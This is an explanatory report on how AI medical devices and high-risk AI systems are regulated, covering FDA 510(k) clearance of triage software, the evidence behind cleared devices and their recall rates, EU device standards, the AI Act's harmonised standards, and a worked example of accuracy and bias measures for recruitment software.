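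The largest omission is time, although the software's purpose is to save it. Viz.ai did try to measure the time saved in its 300 cases. Hospital reports recorded when a radiologist had notified a specialist in 85 of them, and ContaCT had correctly found a blockage in 44 of those 85. In these 44 cases, radiologists took 58.7 minutes on average and ContaCT took 7.3. The FDA acknowledged that using only these cases might bias the result, but thought the difference was too large for bias to explain.

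Aidoc made a similar comparison on 59 cases. Radiologists took an average of 72.6 minutes to open a scan, and BriefCase took 4.5 minutes to send an alert. The average saving of 68 minutes assumes, as Aidoc said, that the radiologist responds to the alert at once. The median saving was 37 minutes, so a few very long waits raised the average.

Later companies reported less about time. In 2026 Aidoc compared the speed of its alerts only with that of the predicate. mlHealth 360 gave no times for Scaida and wrote that "clinical tests were not conducted" because its other tests had shown equivalence. The FDA may have seen more than the public summaries contain. But the special controls still require evidence of effective triage, and over these years the published evidence became more about accuracy and less about whether patients' waits were shorter.

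*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) observed that most analyses concentrate on diagnostic performance while the time saved remains unclear, and used queueing theory to estimate it. A simplified version shows how much depends on the hospital. Suppose one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average, and scans arrive at random. If the radiologist is busy for a proportion ρ of the time, the average wait is

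10 × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) minutes.

If the radiologist always reads flagged scans next, and the program flags a proportion f of all scans, the average wait for a flagged scan is

10 × ρ ÷ (1 − fρ) minutes.

An unflagged scan waits 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as long as a flagged one. If 10 per cent of patients have bleeding and the program has 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, it flags 18 per cent of scans.

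| Radiologist busy | Wait without the program | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Average saving for patients with bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% of the time | 90 minutes | 11 minutes | 107 minutes | 70 minutes |

The program is equally accurate in both hospitals, and its maker would submit the same 510(k), but it saves patients 70 minutes in one hospital and 4 in the other. In the busier hospital, a patient whose bleeding the program misses waits 17 minutes longer than before. The FDA listed this risk to other patients when it authorised ContaCT, but a sensitivity score can't measure it. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* found that the time saved on lung clots in real hospitals varied with how the radiologists worked, in line with a computer model's predictions.

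### Studies of the evidence behind cleared devices

The gaps extend beyond triage software. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, companies reported only retrospective tests, which use data that hospitals already hold. A prospective study follows new patients as they arrive, so it can also show how doctors respond to the device. None of the 54 devices that Wu and colleagues considered high-risk had one. Companies reported testing at more than one site for only 37 devices, and only 17 studies considered performance in different demographic groups.

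A larger review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. It found public reports of clinical performance studies for 505 of them. The companies had done no such study for 218 devices, and the public documents were unclear for the other 180. Only about 8 per cent of the reported studies were prospective, fewer than a third gave data by sex, and fewer than a quarter addressed age groups. Reporting seems to have improved a little since 2021, though the two reviews counted different things.

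To see whether missing evidence matters, Lee and colleagues later matched the 950 devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after allowing for company type, year and medical specialty.

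That supports asking for some validation, but it is weaker evidence for any particular kind. Recalled devices averaged 1.9 recalls each with retrospective validation and 2.0 with prospective validation. Lee and colleagues recommend prospective testing, or clearances that expire without further data. Either might be wise, but their recall figures don't show that prospective tests prevent more recalls than retrospective ones.

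Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of the same 903 devices. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. Much of that difference may have other causes, such as whether a product includes hardware. Products combining software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone. For a typical radiology product with no earlier safety reports, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

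Recalls are also a poor measure of whether AI gives the right answer. They happen only after somebody notices a problem, and a hospital may never connect a late diagnosis with a missing alert. The studies moderately support the view that devices backed by less evidence cause more problems, but they provide almost no support for any particular pass mark.

### The argument over 510(k)

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, criticised the whole 510(k) procedure in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report the FDA had requested. Its committee argued that equivalence to an older device is evidence of safety only if someone has established that the older device is safe. Many early predicates qualified only because they were on sale when Congress passed the device law in 1976. The committee said that 510(k) generally couldn't show whether devices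 were safe and effective, and that the FDA should design a replacement instead of modifying it. It didn't claim that devices on the market were dangerous.

The FDA replied that it should keep 510(k) but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, rejected the report and complained that the committee wanted to replace the existing system with an unspecified and untried one. The complaint was fair because the committee had left the design of the new system to others. But the complaint didn't address the point about what a comparison can prove.

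Part of the committee's criticism does not apply to triage software, because the FDA directly assessed the benefits and risks of ContaCT, the first product in the chain. But a company developing a later product can aim only to match the predicate's accuracy and leave out the time measurements that justified ContaCT's approval.

### Set criteria instead of a predicate's results

In 2018 the FDA said that almost a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. In early 2019 it introduced an optional alternative, the *Safety and Performance Based Pathway*. The FDA publishes performance criteria for a well-understood type of device, and a company shows that its product meets them instead of testing it directly against a predicate. The company must still identify a predicate, and the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. According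 to JD Supra, a company whose device doesn't qualify can still use an ordinary 510(k).

Early candidates included bone screws, spinal plates, coils for MRI scanners and soft contact lenses, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Engineers broadly agree on what to measure for these products and how. Criteria for triage software would be harder to write because the time it saves depends on the hospital. The FDA could still specify a queueing calculation, minimum numbers for each type of bleeding and a threshold with a stated reason. Companies could then see the rule in one place instead of inferring it from their competitors' summaries.

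Published criteria can also go out of date. The FDA's criteria have to reflect the performance of at least one device already on the market, so they may require nothing better than an old product. To keep the criteria in line with recent clearances, the FDA asks companies for summaries of their test results as well as declarations of conformity, as Criterion Edge's *FDA Finalized Two Guidance Documents* explains. With only declarations, the FDA would know that products had passed, but not whether recent products were all passing easily.

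Industry was wary of the pathway for another reason. According to RAPS, companies valued being able to choose among the existing kinds of 510(k) and thought a list of eligible device types might be limiting. The pathway is voluntary, however, and the FDA says companies may use any other approach that satisfies the law.

### Agreeing changes in advance

These comparisons concern a product at one moment, but AI developers often want to retrain a program after they start selling it. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new 510(k). Aidoc said its 2026 aneurysm program differed from the previous version mainly in the algorithm's performance, and the FDA took 285 days to clear it.

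A company can avoid some of these applications by using a predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes in its original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022. The FDA announced its final guidance for AI in the Federal Register (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the final guidance stayed close to the draft, except that it covers all AI rather than only machine learning.

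A plan has three parts. The examples in the table are invented, but the planned change is realistic, since Viz.ai warned hospitals in 2020 to use its bleeding detector only on scans from General Electric machines.

| Part of the plan | What the company sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Retrain the program to accept scans from two more manufacturers |
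| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Test on 200 new scans with bleeding from each manufacturer, and release only if the program flags at least 172 in each set and does no worse on the original scanners |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls them | More hospitals can use the program, but retraining might make it worse on the original scanners |

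The plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a company couldn't use one to turn a triage program into one that makes diagnoses. Aidoc's new aneurysm program probably wouldn't have qualified either, because Aidoc also lowered the program's minimum aneurysm size from 5 to 3 millimetres, which changed the stated use. A plan can't cover improvements the company hasn't thought of yet, and if an update fails the agreed tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

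This makes it easier to improve a program, but not necessarily the test used to judge it. In the example, the company might later learn that time to treatment is a better measure than sensitivity. It could measure both, but it would still have to pass the agreed test and would generally need a new application to replace that test. A company can reduce the problem by writing a demanding protocol at the start, though it has a commercial reason to promise only what it is sure to achieve.

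Congress also required competitors to use as a predicate only the version of a device that the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker later changed under a plan. This prevents a chain of comparisons from relying on versions the FDA never examined. But if a company raised its program's sensitivity from 87 to 95 per cent under a plan, the next company would have to match only the 87 per cent version.

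### Generative AI

Generative AI is harder to fit into any of these procedures. A triage program either flags a scan or doesn't, so a company can count its errors. A program that drafts a radiologist's report could omit a finding, invent one or describe a serious problem as trivial, and two differently worded reports could both be right. If the program runs on another company's general-purpose model, the device maker may not know what will change in the next version and so can't describe the change in a plan.

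The FDA took these questions to its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that advises doctors, and relaxed its approach to some programs that give a single recommendation. Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images. A generative program that interprets scans therefore still needs the FDA's authorisation, and its maker has to persuade the FDA that the chosen tests capture the errors that matter.

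## Medical devices in Europe: when the official list of standards falls behind

In Europe, a device maker has to show that its device meets the safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 26 May 2021. It usually does so with harmonised standards, and it doesn't need an older product for comparison. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body generally checks the evidence before the device goes on sale. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems have the same parts, so the MDR is a close precedent, though not an encouraging one. Five years after the MDR took effect, the European Commission had cited fewer than a quarter of the standards it had asked for.

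### How the list works

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, mostly by adopting international ones. They keep the technical text and add an "Annex Z", which lists the legal requirements each clause covers and notes where the standard falls short. Consultants working for the Commission review each draft at three stages, and the Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It can't cite one without an adequate Annex Z, according to *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024). That non-binding guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a group of national authorities chaired by the Commission.

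The Commission can also write common specifications. Device law has had them for years, mainly for high-risk diagnostic tests. More recent ones cover products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses, and the reprocessing of single-use devices. By 2024, the Commission had never used common specifications as a fallback for missing standards under other product laws.

Notified bodies have to consider cited standards, common specifications, guidance and best practice, even if the maker doesn't claim to follow them. But MDCG stresses that notified bodies aren't allowed to impose a standard. The law also requires makers to take account of the state of the art, and the newest edition of a standard is usually thought to reflect it, even if that edition hasn't been cited. A maker can therefore face two benchmarks: an older edition that gives a presumption of conformity and a newer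 one that its assessor regards as good practice.

### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, is the best example. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with criteria it sets itself. It adds controls where a risk is too high and records everything in a risk management file.

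In October 2010 a regular review confirmed the 2007 edition by a broad majority. A month later the Commission formally objected to the European version. CEN's answer was EN ISO 14971:2012, which had exactly the same requirements as before and new Annexes Z. BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012) reproduces them. (BSI is the British standards body, and also runs a notified body.) CEN listed seven points on which the standard departed, or might seem to depart, from the device directives then in force. Four of them had the most effect on the file:

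| International standard | European annex |
|---|---|
| The maker decides what level of risk is acceptable | The maker must reduce every risk as far as possible, whatever its own threshold |
| Risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for cost | Cost is not a reason to stop |
| One control may be enough | The maker must apply further controls unless they would not improve safety |
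| Safety information for users counts as a control | Information for users does not reduce the risk |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sticking valve in an infusion pump could cause a fatal overdose once in 10 million uses, and the maker's limit is once in a million. Under the international standard, the maker can record the risk as acceptable without reducing it further. Under the annex, it must also fit a second valve if that would make the pump safer, even at €30 a pump, and it can't lower its risk estimate by printing a warning.

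Notified bodies first took this fairly literally. *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), from their European association Team-NB, told makers that assessors would ask whether they had reduced risks as much as possible and done a risk-benefit analysis for all of them. Eighteen months later, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) was milder. Risks had to fall to an "acceptable level", and only those that stayed above it needed their own risk-benefit analysis, alongside one for the device as a whole. A maker could normally stop reducing risks once it had met a harmonised standard for that type of device, and it could count safety instructions as a risk control.

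The directives and the standard had not changed in the meantime. The group argued that "as far as possible", read strictly, gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk, and that the main directive's preamble allowed for economic considerations. This is a reasonable legal argument, but 12 of the group's 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations, and the paper carried a notice that the Commission had not accepted it. The paper had no legal force, but it strongly influenced what went into risk files.

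### Twenty-nine months without a citation

CEN published the next European edition on 18 December 2019, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *EN ISO 14971:2019* (2020). The new edition no longer limited "harm" to physical injury, so makers might have to consider psychological harm, and it put more weight on information from devices already in use. But BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements* explains that CEN published it without any Annex Z, to avoid delaying the technical text. The Commission didn't cite the new edition until 17 May 2022.

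| Cause of the delay | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted request from the Commission for MDR standards | December 2019 to May 2021 | 17 months |
| Request accepted, but annexes not yet published | May to December 2021 | 7 months |
| Annexes published, but standard not yet cited | December 2021 to May 2022 | 5 months |

More than half of the delay came from the process for requesting standards, not from risk management. The Commission can cite a standard only if it has formally requested one. The standards bodies rejected its first request in 2020, and Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*, reported the second. For almost a year after the MDR took effect, manufacturers had no cited risk management standard to use with it.

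Most manufacturers could not simply wait for the official list to be updated. In May 2019 the Commission told an MDCG subgroup that the latest editions of standards should count as the state of the art, whether or not it had cited them. BSI answered manufacturers' questions in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), saying that there was no transition period and that it would expect a plan for the new edition at its next audit or review. According to the programme description of a December 2020 podcast, DEVICE LOVE Live! (2020), BSI was already issuing audit findings against the uncited edition. This claim is second-hand, but it fits what BSI had told its clients.

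BSI's advice wasn't always consistent. In one answer it called the 2019 edition the state of the art for both the old directives and the new regulation, but in another it said the 2012 edition was still the state of the art for the directives. BSI later said that manufacturers certified under the directives could choose either edition.

Device makers moved to the newer edition before the Commission's late citation made it an accepted route, because the law referred to the state of the art and assessors acted on it. Aircraft makers who wanted credit for formal methods had no such help. However, the 2019 edition was an international text that the Commission was widely expected to cite. A company with a better method of its own would still have had to prove equivalence, as in aviation, usually through a detailed comparison with the standard's clauses, according to SGS, a testing and certification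 company.

Unlike the 2012 annexes, the ones CEN finally added had no long list of deviations, but they still left a lot to the assessor. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* points out that, for some requirements, the standard covers the process but not how a maker carries it out for a particular device. The maker's policy on acceptable risk must also satisfy the regulation, and in BSI's reading, makers must still reduce risks as far as possible.

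### Sixty-five standards in five years

ISO 14971 was added to the official list while many other standards were still waiting. BSI's *Standardization request approved for standards to support regulations for medical devices* reports that the Commission's April 2021 request covered 201 revisions and 27 new standards, all due by 27 May 2024. On that date the list had 25 entries. The European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024) records that the request had grown to 277 items for the MDR by October 2024. By then the Commission had also extended the request to December 2028.

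The list is the annex to European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021), which the Commission amends each time it cites more standards.

| Date | Standards cited under the MDR | Share of the 277 items |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 5 | 2% |
| May 2022 | 16 | 6% |
| July 2023 | 17 | 6% |
| October 2024 | 26 | 9% |
| April 2025 | 32 | 12% |
| January 2026 | 48 | 17% |
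| June 2026 | 65 | 23% |

The European Commission added EN 60601-1, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, to the list only with its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026). The standard covers common products such as ventilators and patient monitors. The Commission cited the 2006 text with an amendment from 2024.

In its 2024 slides, the Commission attributed the list's delays to a shortage of experts on the technical committees, long procedures on both sides and the effect of court rulings. One such ruling was the 2016 James Elliott judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Commission then tightened its procedures and since December 2018 has cited standards through formal legal decisions. This gives makers more certainty about the standards on the list, but probably makes it harder to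 keep the list current.

The Commission has sped up, adding 29 standards in the first half of 2026, more than in the first three years. At that rate, it would finish citing the rest around early 2030, more than a year after the request expires. It also has to replace standards already on the list. In January 2026 it cited the 2020 edition of the standard for clinical investigations, and by July it had drafted a decision to replace that edition with the 2026 one. The draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2026), would give manufacturers 18 months to change over.

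The Commission called the shortage one of the most significant problems in implementing the MDR, especially for manufacturers and notified bodies, but it gave no figures for the time or money lost. Any such figure would be hard to interpret, because the MDR also requires more evidence than the directives did, so manufacturers would have faced some of the extra work even with a complete list.

### Guidance from the people who read the files

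With so few standards on the list, makers rely heavily on guidance, some from the MDCG and some from notified bodies. Team-NB (2026) lists a fourth version of its best-practice guidance on submitting technical documentation, as well as papers on the certification process and on clinical evaluation from non-clinical data. None of these documents binds a maker, but a company that wants a quick review has a strong reason to arrange its file as the reviewers have asked.

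The result is much like an accepted compliance route, but without the presumption of conformity. Notified bodies can revise a guidance paper quickly, but they are partly writing the criteria they apply, and few outsiders will notice if those criteria become easier to meet, as they seem to have between 2013 and 2014.

### AI devices under two laws

An AI medical device is a high-risk system under the AI Act if a notified body must assess the device and the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced joint guidance from the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board on how the AI Act and medical device law overlap. The AI Act doesn't change the device's class under the MDR. According to NSF's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), it adds requirements for data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

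For a program that flags bleeding in the brain, the two sets of evidence might look like this:

| Subject | Evidence under the MDR | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Hazards such as missed bleeding, and the controls for them | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination |
| Data | Clinical evidence that the program works as claimed | Where the training data came from, and whether they represent the patients |
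| Users | Instructions, warnings and tests of usability | How a doctor can understand, oversee and overrule the output |
| After sale | Complaints, incidents and clinical follow-up | Logs, and checks that the AI still meets the Act's requirements |

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that the maker can put all this in one technical file and one quality system, provided they fully cover both laws. Al-Faruque's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products under AI Act* (2025) reports that the guidance also addresses changes a maker plans in advance, which the FDA handles through change control plans.

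Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for makers of AI devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, and requires it to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A risk file based on ISO 14971 could plausibly justify limiting the duties that protect health, but the standard's definition of harm does not mention discrimination, so the Commission may find it harder to limit the duties on bias.

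The European Union removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act applies directly, but kept medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed a separate reform of device law that would remove them too. A company designing a medical device for 2028 therefore can't yet be sure how much evidence it will need.

A manufacturer also cannot be sure who will assess its device. Notified bodies that already work under device law may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the duties begin, so a notified body will need its own designation under the AI Act to continue. The EU does allow a single application and assessment for both laws.

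Parliament and the Council also want the Commission to request joint standards for companies covered by both laws, based on the standards already cited under each. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate tests, but the MDR list is three-quarters empty and the AI standards are late too, so the joint standards may have few cited standards to draw on for some time.

The rules for existing products could slow improvement more directly. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of an AI device before the new duties apply, it can keep selling that model without any AI Act evidence until it significantly changes the design. All the duties then apply at once. The maker of a bleeding detector that misses one case in ten might have to weigh the benefit of a better algorithm against the cost of producing a whole new set of evidence.

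## The EU AI Act's standards for high-risk systems

The EU's rules for medical devices took effect while the official list of standards was nearly empty, but the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards were supposed to explain how, but by late October 2026 the Commission had cited only one, which covers how a company organises its work rather than how well its AI performs.

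### What a provider gains by following a standard

Article 40 gives a provider the presumption of conformity only for the requirements that a cited standard covers. A provider could have the presumption for its data and still have to prove by its own means that its system is accurate enough. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, and calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

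The fallback under Article 41 is common specifications. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It said it might fill the gaps with guidance, which is quicker to write but carries no presumption of conformity. The standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines, but the Commission still expected several standards from them, so Article 41's conditions probably weren't met.

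Article 43 determines who checks the evidence before a system goes on sale. The table follows the amended text reproduced in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | What applying the standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, or in some cases the provider | The provider may assess its own system only if it fully applies cited standards or common specifications |
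| Other Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider | It gains the presumption, and nothing else |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names | If the product law lets makers who follow standards assess themselves, they must also apply AI standards or common specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements |

The consequences of departing from a standard therefore vary widely. A face recognition company that replaces part of a standard with a better test needs a notified body to assess its system. It can avoid this by running both tests, at extra cost. Until the Commission cites standards for accuracy, data and the other technical requirements, no biometric provider can choose self-assessment.

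A company that sells recruitment software never needs a notified body to assess it, so nobody outside the company has to review its evidence before the product goes on sale. If the company departs from a standard, it loses the presumption of conformity, but that matters only if an authority later investigates. The pressure to follow the standards is therefore weaker than it is for medical devices. Even so, the standards are the main outside influence on what the company tests, because no outside review is required.

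### From the request to the postponement

The dates below come from the Official Journal and the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, before the Act is law |
| April 2025 | They miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and sets a new deadline of August |
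| August 2025 | They miss that one too |
| October 2025 | They adopt measures to speed up the work |
| July 2026 | Parliament and the Council postpone the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for Annex III uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

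JTC 21, the joint committee that writes the standards, had existed since June 2021, but its drafts still had serious problems when about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all of them in February 2025. According to the Commission, the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. With the new deadline in June, the committee had about two months to deal with these problems and finish the procedure.

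A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then a formal vote by the national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the delayed AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry went well. JTC 21 would leave the comments for the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the standard was published. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary.

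The measure saves time, but it could make a text with known faults an accepted compliance route. Correcting the faults would require a new edition and a new citation, and the equivalent step took 29 months for the medical device risk management standard. The first AI standard seems to have had its vote after all, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that voting closed on 11 June 2026.

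In Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Although following a standard is voluntary, the lack of standards helped delay a binding law by 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for products.

The Commission had proposed that the duties begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This was probably wise, because companies that help write the standards are also subject to the law, and a start date that depended on the standards would have given them a reason to work slowly. But the duties will now apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready.

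### EN 18286: a standard for managing the work

Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records through which a company controls its work. The system must cover 13 subjects, including a compliance strategy, testing procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents.

Many companies already had a management system under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, or ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because of how it defines risk. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's aims, which would include a failed product launch, whereas in the AI Act it means the probability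 and severity of harm.

BSI (2026) compared both standards with Article 17. Neither covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 covers data management, but a company may choose which of the controls to use.

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill these gaps. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines quality as compliance with everything the Act requires of providers. It has clauses on assigning responsibility, staff competence, system design and testing, suppliers, later changes, monitoring after sale and correcting failures. A company can adapt its procedures to its size and add them to an existing quality system, such as a medical device maker's under ISO 13485. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as a set of controls that companies can implement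 and auditors can check.

An annex to the finished standard, EN 18286, links it to only two parts of the Act. These are Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The annex does not cover the next part of Article 11(1), under which the documentation must demonstrate compliance with the technical requirements. An authority must therefore presume that a provider following the standard has a proper management system and up-to-date documentation, but it doesn't have to presume that the documentation demonstrates compliance.

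EN 18286 gives companies a procedure for acting on an error limit, but the limit itself has to come from somewhere else. Suppose a company tests its recruitment software every three months, as its procedures require, and each time records that the software rejects a third of the suitable applicants. Its management system may be in perfect order up to that point. A good management system should also lead the company to correct the fault, but only if somebody has decided that a third is too many.

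The Commission cited the standard quickly. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), 11 weeks after CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). One likely reason is that Commission officials had followed the drafting throughout. Seven of them are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but don't write or vote. The Commission also reviews AI standards with its own staff, while it relied on outside consultants to review medical device standards.

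### The drafts on risk, data, accuracy and security

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, though many are technical reports or general standards that won't give a presumption of conformity. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are confidential. The public can comment on a draft only when it reaches the enquiry stage. But Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the Act set out what the standards have to help providers demonstrate.

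| Draft | Evidence the provider needs under the Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from misuse; the measures taken; test results | The test thresholds, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data sets (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283) | Where the data came from and how the provider prepared them; checks that they are relevant and sufficiently representative; a search for bias | Which groups to compare, by what measure, and how representative is enough |
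| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Accuracy figures for the user instructions; performance when there are errors or faults | Which measure of accuracy to use, and what level is "appropriate" |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Protection against poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidential data | Which attackers to prepare for, and how many successful attacks are tolerable |

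The Act requires a provider to test its system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Defining the thresholds in advance is a useful safeguard because it prevents the provider from picking ones its results already meet, but the provider still chooses the thresholds.

The standards could reduce this freedom by prescribing methods. In its original request, the Commission asked for tools and metrics to measure accuracy in particular kinds of system, where justified. JTC 21's separate projects on evaluating computer vision and language processing come closest to prescribing a test. The general drafts cover too many uses to set a single pass mark, but they can require a provider to choose a suitable measure, justify it and report the result. They might also list measures to choose from.

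Cybersecurity is a partial exception because it has a second accepted route, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. A provider might have evidence of meeting the Cyber Resilience Act before prEN 18282 is ready.

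### A recruitment program

In this invented example, a company sells a program that reads job applications and shortlists candidates. To test it, the company collects 10,000 applications that it did not use in training and asks experienced recruiters to judge which applicants are suitable. It then compares the program's shortlist with their judgement.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
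| Suitable, according to the recruiters | 3,200 (40%) | 600 (30%) |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 2,560 | 480 |
| Unsuitable but shortlisted | 480 | 140 |
| All shortlisted | 3,040 (38%) | 620 (31%) |

The program agrees with the recruiters on 8,620 applications, so its accuracy is 86.2 per cent. If the company set a minimum of 85 per cent beforehand, the program passes. Accuracy is a poor measure for some jobs, though. If only 5 in 100 applicants were suitable, a program that rejected everybody would be 95 per cent accurate.

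Whether the program treats older applicants fairly depends on the measure:

- It misses 20 per cent of the suitable applicants in each age group, so by this measure it is fair.
- It shortlists 38 per cent of younger applicants and 31 per cent of older ones, so an older applicant has about 18 per cent less chance of an interview.
- Among those it shortlists, 84 per cent of the younger applicants are suitable, compared with 77 per cent of the older ones.

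No program could make all three measures equal for both groups. If it shortlisted the same share of each group, and the same share of those shortlisted were suitable, then suitable people on the shortlist would make up the same share of each group's applicants. But 40 per cent of the younger applicants are suitable and only 30 per cent of the older ones, so the program would miss a larger share of the suitable younger applicants. The company has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and more data won't settle it. The recruiters may also have underrated older people, and if so, the equal miss rates hide a bias that was already in the ratings.

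Another problem is that error rates for small groups are imprecise. Suppose the program misses 10 of 50 suitable applicants with a disability. The miss rate is again 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10 to 34 per cent, so the company can't tell whether the program misses one in ten of these people or one in three.

A provider may not know which people belong to the groups its system could be biased against. EU law gives special protection to data about health and ethnic origin, though not to data about age. The AI Act's new Article 4a lets a provider use specially protected data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

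The full set of evidence might look like this:

| Subject | What the company measures or records | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Ways the program could harm applicants, such as penalising career breaks | How much unfair rejection is acceptable |
| Data | The employers, jobs and years that the training data come from, and gaps for particular groups | Whether data from one country are good enough for another |
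| Bias | Shortlisting and error rates for each group | Which groups to examine, and which kind of equality to aim for |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the recruiters on new applications | Whether recruiters' judgement, or later performance in the job, is the right comparison |
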